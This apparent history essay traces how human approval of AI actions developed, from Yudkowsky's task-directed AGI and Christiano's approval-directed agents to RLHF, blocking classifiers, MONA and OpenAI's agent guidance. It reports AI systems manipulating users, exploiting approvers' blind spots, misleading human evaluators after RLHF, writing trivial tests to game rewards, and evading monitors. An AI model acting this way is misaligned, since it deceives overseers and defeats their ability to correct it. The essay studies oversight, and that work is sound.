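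One commenter objected that a tool only reports which plans would score highest, and that the scores don't depend on whether people accept a plan. Another replied that they do if the scoring takes account of how people respond to seeing the plan. Much of the disagreement is about whether the scoring includes those responses. If a program rates each plan as if someone had already adopted it, making the plan more attractive to people does not raise its rating. But a plan's real results depend on whether people accept it and carry it out fully, so a designer who wants realistic ratings will be tempted to include their reactions.

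### An AI that asks before and during a task

By 2016 Yudkowsky was giving human checks a larger role in a series of pages on the reference website Arbital. The pages are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a very wide range of intellectual tasks. *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows human orders of limited scope. The alternative is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Other pages in the series repeatedly use painting cars pink as an example of a limited order.

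A task-directed system can ask its user questions before and during the task. It needs only enough power to do the job, and gains nothing from further effort once the job is done. Its designers must specify what counts as doing the job safely, which may be easier than specifying everything people value. Yudkowsky still expected the problem to be extremely hard. The design also has a drawback, because a powerful system that follows orders may tempt the people who give them.

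In a discussion attached to the page, Yudkowsky described the procedure, in which people give the system a short-term objective and it describes its plan and the probable consequences. They check the description, the system carries out the plan, and they look at the results before asking for anything else. Throughout, the system tries to avoid needless effects and reports any large effects it expects. Yudkowsky accepted that it would ask some unnecessary questions, but nobody would have to teach it to predict exactly what people would consider harmful. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that a sovereign would be much harder to build.

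This was consistent with Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky in 2012, that human review should not be treated as a substitute for making the system itself safe. A task-directed system still needs safe goals because it acts, but review reduces how much its designers have to get right. This check is weaker than Karnofsky's because it depends on the system recognising when it should ask, whereas a tool cannot act at all.

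Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* required the system to ask before developing new technology or taking over new resources. It also called for an abort button that would stop both the AI and whatever it had set in motion, including any machines it had built. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, Yudkowsky added that users must be able to verify through further questions that a plan is acceptable, because their consent alone does not show this.

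He also listed ways that questioning the user could fail. The system has to flag everything that is actually bad, which pushes its designers towards a broad definition of what might be bad. The user may then have time to check only a thousand of the flagged items, and the dangerous one may not be among them. A commenter on *Low impact*, another page in the series, feared that any check strict enough to catch disasters would also flag huge numbers of harmless actions.

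The user then has to recognise which of the flagged items are bad, and the system has to explain why it flagged them. Explaining may be impossible, just as a professional Go player may be unable to explain to an amateur why a move is a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that if users can only trust the system, its designers might as well tell it to avoid everything it would have flagged.

Asking also gives the system opportunities to influence the answer. If the user rejects some plans and the system searches for others, it may find a bad plan that the user doesn't recognise as bad. Yudkowsky argued more generally in *User manipulation* that a system that takes instructions will, by default, predict more success when the instructions are easy, and so has an incentive to steer people towards easy ones.

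Even if a system asks well, its developers may find the questions tiresome and remove them. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* warns of the temptation to skip the check once the system guesses correctly 99% of the time, when safety might require 99.999999%. At a hundred requests a day, 99% accuracy means an average of one wrong guess a day, while 99.999999% means one in about 2,700 years.

### What a reviewer would need to know

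Suppose a user types "clean up my old files", and the agent proposes to delete 1,200 files that nobody has opened for two years, freeing 40 gigabytes. Even if the proposal is accurate, the user still cannot tell whether to approve it.

The person reviewing the plan needs to know what the agent took "old" to mean. People keep wills, tax records and family photographs for years without opening them, so the date a file was last opened is a poor guide to its value. The reviewer also needs to know whether deletion is permanent and whether other copies exist. If the folder synchronises with other computers, the files may disappear from a relative's machine as well. Karnofsky's second step also calls for alternatives, and an obvious one is to move the files to an external drive.

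A list of all 1,200 names would be complete, but few people would read it. The agent has to choose what to include, and it can't choose well without knowing what the user cares about. Yudkowsky had used a similar example to argue against Karnofsky in 2012. When asked for a plan's effects, an AI that doesn't know people value music might say the plan would free up storage and not mention that the plan would also overwrite everyone's music collection. If its designers told it to report every change to every file, people would miss the important changes.

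A more useful proposal would group the files by what the user could lose. It might say that 1,150 are installers and other files the user can download again, 38 are photographs with no other copy, and 12 are in a folder shared with the user's sister. The user could approve the first group at once and open some of the photographs. They should be able to check the backup program's own records to confirm that no other copy exists, because otherwise they are relying on the agent's claim about the most important fact. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists how an agent should help a person verify its behaviour and how much detail it should give among the difficulties facing designers of modern agents.

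The agent could also change the plan so that the user needs to know less before approving it. If it moves the files to a holding folder for a month before deleting them, a mistaken approval does little harm as long as someone notices within the month. For many everyday tasks, changing the plan in this way is probably a better use of a designer's effort than writing a longer explanation.

### The cost of waiting

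The user might need five minutes to read even the improved proposal, while the agent can finish the job in seconds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who preferred a system that predicts the person's answer, made a similar objection in the Arbital discussion. He argued that involving people in every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical, especially if those people needed help from other AI systems that also had to consult people.

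The essayist Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, predicted that economic pressure would push people to replace tools with agents. He relied on Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseers account for half the delay can therefore at most double its speed by using faster machines. As the machine gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the time, so the owner gains more by removing the person. For example, if an agent works for nine minutes and waits one minute for approval, making the agent ten times faster cuts the job to 1.9 minutes, more than half of which is waiting.

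Gwern also expected the person to contribute less over time, because people check less as they come to trust a system. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the humans left most of the play to the program, but still improved results by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, teams lost more and more games through human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

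Gwern's other main argument was that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to examine and which experiments to run, and it can refrain from acting when acting would not help. It should therefore do at least as well as a tool, given enough experience to learn when to refrain. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift from tools to agents, but thought the pressure to make it would persist.

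The prediction looked doubtful in early 2023, when the leading language models mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. It looks much more plausible now that coding agents run commands themselves and, on several of Anthropic's plans, a model has replaced the user as the default approver. The pressure is weakest where a mistake would do much more harm than the wait. A minute's delay before every file search would make an agent nearly useless, but the same delay is easily justified before the agent permanently deletes the only copy of someone's photographs.

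## Acting on predicted approval, 2014 to 2016

Paul Christiano's answer to the cost of waiting was an agent that predicts what the person would say and acts on the prediction. He set out the idea in December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, using a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating:

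chosen action = arg maxₐ E[R(a)]

Here *a* is any available action, and R(a) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it after long thought. E is Arthur's expectation of that rating, and "arg max" selects the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called Hugh the overseer. Hugh rarely gives an actual rating, so the work doesn't stop while he thinks.

Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks the action it expects to have the best outcome. A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win. Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, and so passes over a brilliant move that Hugh would mistake for a blunder. The weaker of the two therefore limits the quality of play, because a move has to look good to both.

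Christiano argued that Hugh would still have reason to use Arthur, because a hypothetical rating takes none of Hugh's time and he can therefore oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would judge a split-second choice of Arthur's if Hugh had hours to think and computers and assistants to help him. And Hugh's ratings can apply to much smaller decisions than chess moves, such as which line of play the program should explore next. Billions of small choices that each make sense to Hugh could add up to better chess than he can play.

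### What a rating has to express

Christiano gave an example of why the overseer can't simply mark the best action as right and the others as wrong. Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, a fatal fall and an unnecessary detour both get 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses.

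Christiano suggested that Hugh judge an action by what Arthur could have known, and rate a crossing highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He also suggested that Hugh's ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If a safe crossing scores 1 and a collapse scores 0, Hugh has to rate an unnecessary detour at about 0.99 before Arthur will choose the detour.

A permission prompt collects much less information than this because the user answers only yes or no. A system that learns from those answers has no record of how much harm a refused command would have done.

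### Why Christiano expected mild failures

Christiano expected that if an apathetic Hugh would rate actions only superficially, the resulting agent would be careless in the same way. He also expected Hugh to notice the problem quickly, unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it.

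Christiano expected much the same if the agent misjudged the overseer. Even a crude predictor can learn that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. When the agent is badly confused, Hugh, the overseer, can approve of the action "consult Hugh". He added that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make the agent ask even if it already knows the answer. An agent with that habit will also ask when it is confident but wrong.

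About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he applied the rule to an agent that has been told to turn off but calculates that it would be more useful running. The agent shuts down if the user would approve of its doing so. Its estimate of its own usefulness affects the decision only to the extent that it would change the user's judgement.

In the same post he argued that people can judge actions more easily than outcomes. Rating a whole possible future might require more wisdom than anyone has, but an overseer can rate an action knowing only what the agent knows. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the agent's evidence.

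This is still difficult once the agent knows more than any person, so Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer and the agent together. People would start with simple agents they could easily judge. Those agents would then advise the overseer of slightly more capable successors, or oversee the successors themselves. Each overseer would have to recognise a real improvement and approve of being assisted or replaced by a stronger overseer. Small steps make that easier, but an unnoticed mistake at one step would carry over to the next, and Christiano had no experiment showing how often this would happen.

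### Consulting a person once in 100,000 decisions

An agent needs some real answers to predict the rest. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that, whenever it would otherwise need a human's decision, chooses at random whether to ask. If the probability of asking is, for example, 0.001%, a system that makes a million decisions a day asks about ten questions. Whether or not it asks, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on the prediction.

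The person can take hours or days to answer, because the system has already acted. The answer trains the predictor and gives the word "would" a definite meaning, since the system is predicting the result of an experiment that people sometimes carry out. Christiano noted that a person who stepped in only once a century might forget what they were supposed to do, but one operator could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines.

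He thought the arrangement would help most where nobody can write down every consideration in advance. Under a simple rule for buying assets, a system might buy whatever it expects to be worth more tomorrow. That rule would allow purchases that are legally doubtful or politically embarrassing, whereas a system that was good at predicting its owner's judgments would expect the owner to object to them.

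With a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from something a real human overseer would also have allowed. A weak predictor will miss things that a person would have caught. Christiano proposed recording the circumstances of past decisions and testing whether a machine or a hurried human better predicts what a person would conclude after long deliberation. He accepted, however, that every form of oversight depends on the system's cooperation. A system that acts on predictions of its overseer's answers is nearly always checking itself.

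The Future of Life Institute funded a $50,000 grant to study this approach. On the grant's web page, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano wrote that human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable. The institute also supported the wider series of posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

### A scheme with two learners

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure that uses two learning algorithms, A and B. Christiano thought a programmer could have written the procedure at the time, though it would have performed worse than the best existing systems.

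1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability the system simply carries it out.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system carries out the action.
3. If B challenges it, the system holds the action and notifies a human operator.
4. The operator examines the proposal with help from as many AI assistants as she likes. The assistants follow the same procedure, except that B checks everything they propose.
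5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 for the challenge.
6. The system discards the challenged action, whatever its score, and asks A for another.

Suppose A makes 10,000 proposals, and assume that B challenges a fifth of those it sees.

| What happens to the proposal | Number |
|---|---|
| The system carries it out unchecked | 9,900 |
| B checks it and lets it through | 80 |
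| B challenges it and the operator scores it | 20 |

The operator does 20 reviews, giving two scores in each, instead of making the 10,000 decisions that a prompt for every action would require. A replaces the 20 discarded proposals. The replacements go through the same 1% check and add almost no reviews.

The operator's assistants can greatly increase the number of reviews. Suppose they take four actions in total for each review. If B checks all four and challenges them at the same rate as before, each review leads to 0.8 more on average. Those reviews need assistants too, so the expected total is 20 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 100. With five assistant actions per review, each review leads to one more on average, and the expected total is infinite. The operator can stop this by judging some challenges unaided, but then she loses the help that was supposed to let her judge work beyond her own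 ability.

The random check directly prevents little harm. If 50 of the 10,000 proposals would do harm, and B recognises every harmful proposal it sees, the check stops 0.5 of them on average. The protection has to come from training, in which A learns to propose actions that would score well if the operator reviewed them. Because the reviews are random, A has to do this every time.

A receives a score only when B challenges it, so if neither learner recognises a certain kind of harm, the operator never sees an example and A never learns to avoid it. B gets 0 for staying silent, so a challenge is worthwhile for B only if the operator is more likely than not to consider it appropriate. She should therefore reward B for questioning an action with a 5% chance of disaster, even if the action turns out to be harmless.

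Christiano listed three other requirements. The system must be able to explain its proposals nearly as well as it can choose them, which he called a tall order. Training a drone to fly, for example, is much easier than training it to explain why a particular motor adjustment was appropriate. The operator and her assistants must be able to use the explanations to tell good actions from bad ones. The system must also be unable to find bad proposals that are immune to criticism, including any that would impair the operator's judgement just by being shown to her.

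He had earlier recommended passing the learners' output through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He dropped the filter because the learners might implicitly communicate with it, so its limitations guaranteed nothing. He wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

### The pseudo-genie

In late 2015 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued on Arbital about predicted approval. Yudkowsky favoured a task-directed AGI that actually asks its user questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a genie. To avoid constant consultation, Christiano offered a way to convert any genie into a "pseudo-genie". Wherever the genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the person's response and acts as if the person had given it.

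His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or the original genie would have failed too. His strong claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. He also thought that a genie needs to predict people well anyway, because otherwise it can't carry out an instruction without doing something its user would consider harmful.

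Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a genie has to predict. A cautious genie could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. He thought the genie's simpler rules about side effects were plausibly much easier to learn than everything people want.

Christiano expected prediction errors, but didn't think they would look malignant. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that a pseudo-genie would predict him giving instructions that led to his own death. Yudkowsky said yes, and that an early genie might make mistakes about people that no person would make. He doubted that every fatal outcome with a later genie would involve a prediction error. Other pressures in the system might steer it toward a proposal that, if shown to Christiano, would lead him to "approve something extreme by mistake." The system would correctly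 predict his approval, and the proposal would kill him.

Better prediction doesn't solve this problem, because the mistake is in the person's own judgement. Suppose one in a million possible actions is harmful but would get the person's highest rating. An agent that considers a hundred options has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. An agent that searches a billion options will find about a thousand, and because it picks the highest-rated action, it will favour these over sensible actions rated slightly lower. The same person's approval can therefore be a safe guide for a weak agent but not for a strong one.

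Christiano partly accepted this. He thought a classifier could learn to recognise most instructions that a person would vigorously object to, as long as it was checking predictions of what the person would say. He agreed that the classifier might fail if something had optimised the plans to get past it, but he thought such optimisation should never happen.

The pseudo-genie comes closer to meeting this condition than Arthur does. Arthur's rule is a search through a billion alternatives for the one that will most impress an approver. The pseudo-genie predicts instructions by imitating the person, and people don't choose instructions that way. Christiano acknowledged in the exchange that approval-direction might introduce concerns that imitation does not. But an agent that imitates a person can't find a good instruction that the person would never have thought of.

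Yudkowsky (2015) responded to the two claims on 31 December. He mostly accepted the weak one, but cautioned that someone who answers the hundredth question without having seen the other 99 might answer differently from someone who dealt with all of them. He also granted that if a genie could predict its orders reliably and completely, converting it would take much less work than building it. But he expected that most genies worth building would not predict their orders that well at the most critical moments.

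His main objection to the strong claim was that an error can be obvious to people and still be a reasonable guess for the machine. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The person says "red" for each of the first nine, which contain red balls. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which is full of white balls, and the person is astonished at its stupidity. The barrels' contents stand for aspects of people's values that earlier answers don't reveal. He thought these cases were the reason to keep real people involved.

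Yudkowsky was more worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose the user would make some vital correction about once in every hundred rounds of instructions. A system that always acts on its best guess would go through all hundred rounds without the correction, because in any single round the guess that the user won't make it is right 99% of the time. If the system instead drew its predicted answers at random in the right proportions, with an independent 1% chance of the correction each round, it would still miss the correction in about 37% of hundred-round runs. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would become increasingly confident that the correction was due. He thought a predictor with partial coverage might well not, particularly if the decline were gradual, over a million rounds.

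The argument depends on assumptions that neither of them could test in 2015. Christiano assumes that the predictor's errors resemble ordinary misunderstandings, that the person answers sensibly, and that nothing has selected the plans for their ability to win approval. Yudkowsky assumes either a search that is guided by predicted approval and powerful enough to reach the person's blind spots, or a long run of small errors that nobody is there to correct. He compared the problem to a space shuttle, in which one faulty seal can destroy everything, and suspected that Christiano did not share his sense of danger. Christiano thought their practical disagreements came more from different approaches to research than from different levels of optimism.

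### Single actions and long sequences

The danger also depends on whether the overseer rates whole plans or single actions. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans, and an agent that searches them for the highest predicted approval is far more likely to find one that wins approval by mistake than an agent that chooses among ten actions at a time. An agent rated on each action also has no reason to use its first step to secure a favourable rating for its twentieth, because it chooses each step only for that step's rating.

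This protection is incomplete because a single action can be large. An email is one action, and the number of possible emails is enormous. A program thousands of lines long may also count as one action if the agent submits it all at once.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method built on the same distinction. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise the total of its present and future rewards. Their method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and the agent never learns from how its actions turn out later.

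In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. When trained with step-by-step approval, it earned less training reward but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. They also found that harmful multi-step strategies could return if the overseer based approval on observed outcomes. They proved that their method removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, though it leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer about the present action.

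Those results assume a good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced exact approval with approval predicted by a trained model, in a simple grid world where an agent can score extra points by interfering with a camera. In the original results, ordinary training produced interference 91.5% of the time. Exact approval reduced it to zero, and the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also had no interference, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably learned too little to do the task or to interfere with the camera. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether predicted approval stays safe once the agent is competent.

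There is direct evidence, for single answers, that training for approval can teach a model to exploit the approver's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on a reward that reflected whether the answer was correct. The models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were correct. With the accurate reward, correctness rose while human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers. On some questions, these models answered correctly but their explanations didn't convince people. The results support a mild form of Yudkowsky's concern, since the models trained on the imperfect reward exploited ordinary human weaknesses without anything like a superhuman search.

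### Christiano's own worries

Christiano published his doubts along with the proposal. He was unsure, though cautiously optimistic, whether an approval-directed agent could be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and whether programmers could define approval through examples alone. He thought the more important question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour inside it. To predict Hugh well, Arthur might have to plan its own calculations, and that planning could itself be goal-directed. Christiano hoped to apply the approval rule to these calculations too, so that Arthur would perform each one because Hugh would approve of it. An agent built this way would have no reason to search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

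He also worried that an imaginary overseer who thinks for a very long time might come to care about different things, so he preferred that the agent predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. If the agent learns from recorded ratings, someone other than Hugh might enter false ones. The agent might also conclude that it was inside a simulation and try to please whoever was running it.

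The effort of collecting human feedback remained a practical obstacle, even to experiments. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano suggested training a separate evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the main system, while people continued to correct the evaluator. People could focus on the cases where their feedback would be most informative. He thought asking them which of several answers was best might work better than asking for a score, because comparisons remain usable as the system improves, whereas someone would have to keep adjusting a fixed scale.

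Some products now also replace most human answers with a model's, as Anthropic's auto mode does for permission prompts. Their designers may not have taken the idea from Christiano, since a company whose users accept nearly every prompt has an obvious reason to automate the answer. The designs also differ in a way that matters for safety, because Arthur uses predicted approval to choose its actions, so its search selects directly for the approver's mistakes. In auto mode, the model that judges a command is separate from the agent that proposes it, and the software enforces the model's decision. The agent might still learn to exploit the approver's mistakes if its developers trained it on the approver's decisions.

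## How human approval entered laboratory research and guidance, 2016 to 2024

In June 2016 Christiano and five other researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They made the cost of human feedback one of the paper's five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They thought researchers could usually discuss accidents more productively without invoking superintelligence, and their main example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

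An office-cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. A user could judge its work best by examining the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training attempt. Training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on both by hiding the mess under a rug. Amodei and colleagues used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting good behaviour from a small amount of careful human judgement.

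"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested experiments in which an agent is evaluated on all its attempts but sees its score on only a random 10% of them. The agent would have to learn which easily observed signs predict the score. In another version, the agent chooses when to ask for its score, so it also has to learn which requests are worth a person's time.

Amodei and colleagues gave approval before an action only a short paragraph, in their discussion of how an agent can safely try things it has never done. They suggested that the agent check potentially unsafe actions with a person, but thought these actions might be too many or come too fast for anyone to judge. The agent would therefore have to be good at telling which actions are risky. It would also need something safe to do while it waited. A coding agent can usually stop, but a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage if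 it stops suddenly.

Nine years later, researchers were still working on when an agent should ask permission. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the person and the agent as players in a game, and proves that under certain conditions the agent can keep oversight to a minimum without losing its safety guarantees.

### Moving approval into training

By 2017 Christiano was at OpenAI, where he and colleagues there and at DeepMind tested whether a model could stand in for a person's ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Three processes ran at once:

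1. The agent acted in the simulator and learned to maximise the reward that a second model, the reward model, predicted.
2. The software chose pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person marked the better clip, declared a tie or said that they couldn't compare them.
3. The reward model adjusted its estimates to fit the person's choices.

If the reward model's estimates for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with this probability:

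P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on all the simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent did better than ordinary training in the driving game Enduro but never passed the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the human work for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared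 with $25 for computing.

As Christiano had expected, comparisons worked better than scores on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The researchers tried to find the most informative clips by choosing those on which several reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

If people give their approval during training, nobody has to wait for it when the agent acts later. One judgement can influence millions of later actions, and people can teach behaviour that they recognise but could not demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. The drawback is that the person judges an action after the agent has taken it. This is harmless in a simulator, where a robot can fall repeatedly without damage, but a bad rating cannot undo a real action such as deleting a file.

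The reward model is also reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

Once training ends, this method provides no external gate. The agent may have learned to ask before deleting things, but it imposes that gate on itself. Training can teach an agent what people generally approve of, but people who rated clips months earlier can't know whether a particular programmer meant the local branches or the shared ones, so only that programmer can authorise the deletion.

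### A person at the gate, then a classifier

A month after the preferences experiments, four researchers at Oxford and Stanford reported a test of blocking an agent's actions in real time (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*). They wanted the agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games.

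| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result after a classifier replaced the person |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

For about four and a half hours, William Saunders or Girish Sastry watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent chose a forbidden move, the overseer blocked it and the agent received a penalty. The software then substituted a safe move or made the agent choose again. A classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, learned to imitate the overseer from the record of these decisions. Once it did well on held-back examples, it replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

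The classifier scored each move by how dangerous it looked and blocked any that scored above a threshold. To avoid missing a catastrophe, the researchers could start with a very low threshold, which also blocked many harmless moves, and raise it until the agent could learn the game. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

In Pong the classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. Road Runner was harder because the agent could die in more ways, and because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it could score more easily than on the second. An early classifier kept deaths low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent came across a situation unlike the classifier's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the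 level without oversight.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels on 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier cut deaths by a factor of 20, but the final rate was still about 100 deaths per million frames. Predicted approval therefore worked when the forbidden outcome was simple, but fell short when the agent could gain by finding the predictor's mistakes. Yudkowsky had worried about roughly this situation in 2015, although this agent found the mistake by trial and error.

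Even these tests were easy in one respect, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong can result from an error hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would need to understand the game well to block that error.

The researchers also tried penalising forbidden moves without blocking them, and those agents never stopped making them. The Pong agents learned to avoid the forbidden area, but then encountered it so rarely that they forgot how bad it was. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the classifier's protection attempted about one forbidden move in every hundred games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. Karnofsky had suggested that people might eventually remove a gate after an agent had behaved well for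 a while, and these results are evidence against doing so. They apply less directly to a coding agent whose developer does not train it further between releases.

Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human time their method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total time and t is the time a person takes to judge one observation. N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations a person must judge to find one of them. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that cautious from the start, training the classifier would have taken about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

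A more careful agent therefore makes an automatic approver harder to build, because the agent supplies fewer examples of what to refuse. The researchers suggested having agents look for catastrophes early in training, or calling the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The software could also hold an unfamiliar action until a person had time to judge it. But whatever decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, the same difficulty Amodei and colleagues had pointed out.

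Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the human work involved. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that learn from human intervention generally still rely on an operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* instead has a second learned agent make those decisions, with the person as a backup.

### From too little time to too little understanding

In the 2016 version of the oversight problem, people could judge the work well if they had enough time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers, defined the problem more broadly as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Hiring more reviewers can make up for a shortage of time, but it won't help if none of them can follow the work.

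Bowman and colleagues proposed studying the problem with tasks that specialists can do but neither ordinary people nor current AI systems can do alone. In their experiments, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without help. This is encouraging for giving approvers an AI adviser, although the assistant was helping to answer questions, not asking for permission to act.

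In a 2023 statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI acknowledged that training on human feedback depends on people's ability to supervise, and wrote that it "will not work for superintelligence". Researchers in a related field, AI control, study how a less capable but more trusted model, or a person, can check a model that might resist oversight. Progress on the broader oversight problem has stayed mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

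### OpenAI's guidance for agents

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company running the service could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the agent spend money, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted agreement on what each should do.

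"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommended requiring human approval where even a small chance of error is too much, as with a large, irreversible payment. It also recommended that agents be unable to take some actions at all, possibly including controlling weapons. The company running an agent could also make it stop periodically until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue.

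For less serious actions, they suggested giving the user a record to read afterwards. This slows the agent much less than asking first, so records can cover many more actions, though those actions should be easier to reverse. This is a sensible way to divide an approver's limited attention, but someone has to know in advance which actions are reversible. For example, the user who bought the ticket to Japan might have assumed that it was refundable.

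Shavit and colleagues expected approval to fail when users don't know enough to understand what they are approving, or have so many requests that they must answer each one quickly. They asked how to keep reviews of high-stakes actions from becoming a "rubber stamp", and mentioned minimum review times as a possible answer. People could still wait out a minimum time without reading the request. The guidance reports no experiments on this, although studies of phone permissions a decade earlier had shown how little attention people pay to routine requests.

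They also noted that a person in the loop can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as assigning legal liability. This could give a company a reason to keep an approver who catches very few errors.

If people don't have time to read an agent's records, a second AI system could monitor the agent. Shavit and colleagues thought this would be much faster and cheaper than human monitoring, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent could double the cost of running it. The monitor might also fail on the same inputs as the agent, and companies competing on price would be tempted to spend less on it. The model approvers of 2026 can also refuse an action before it happens.

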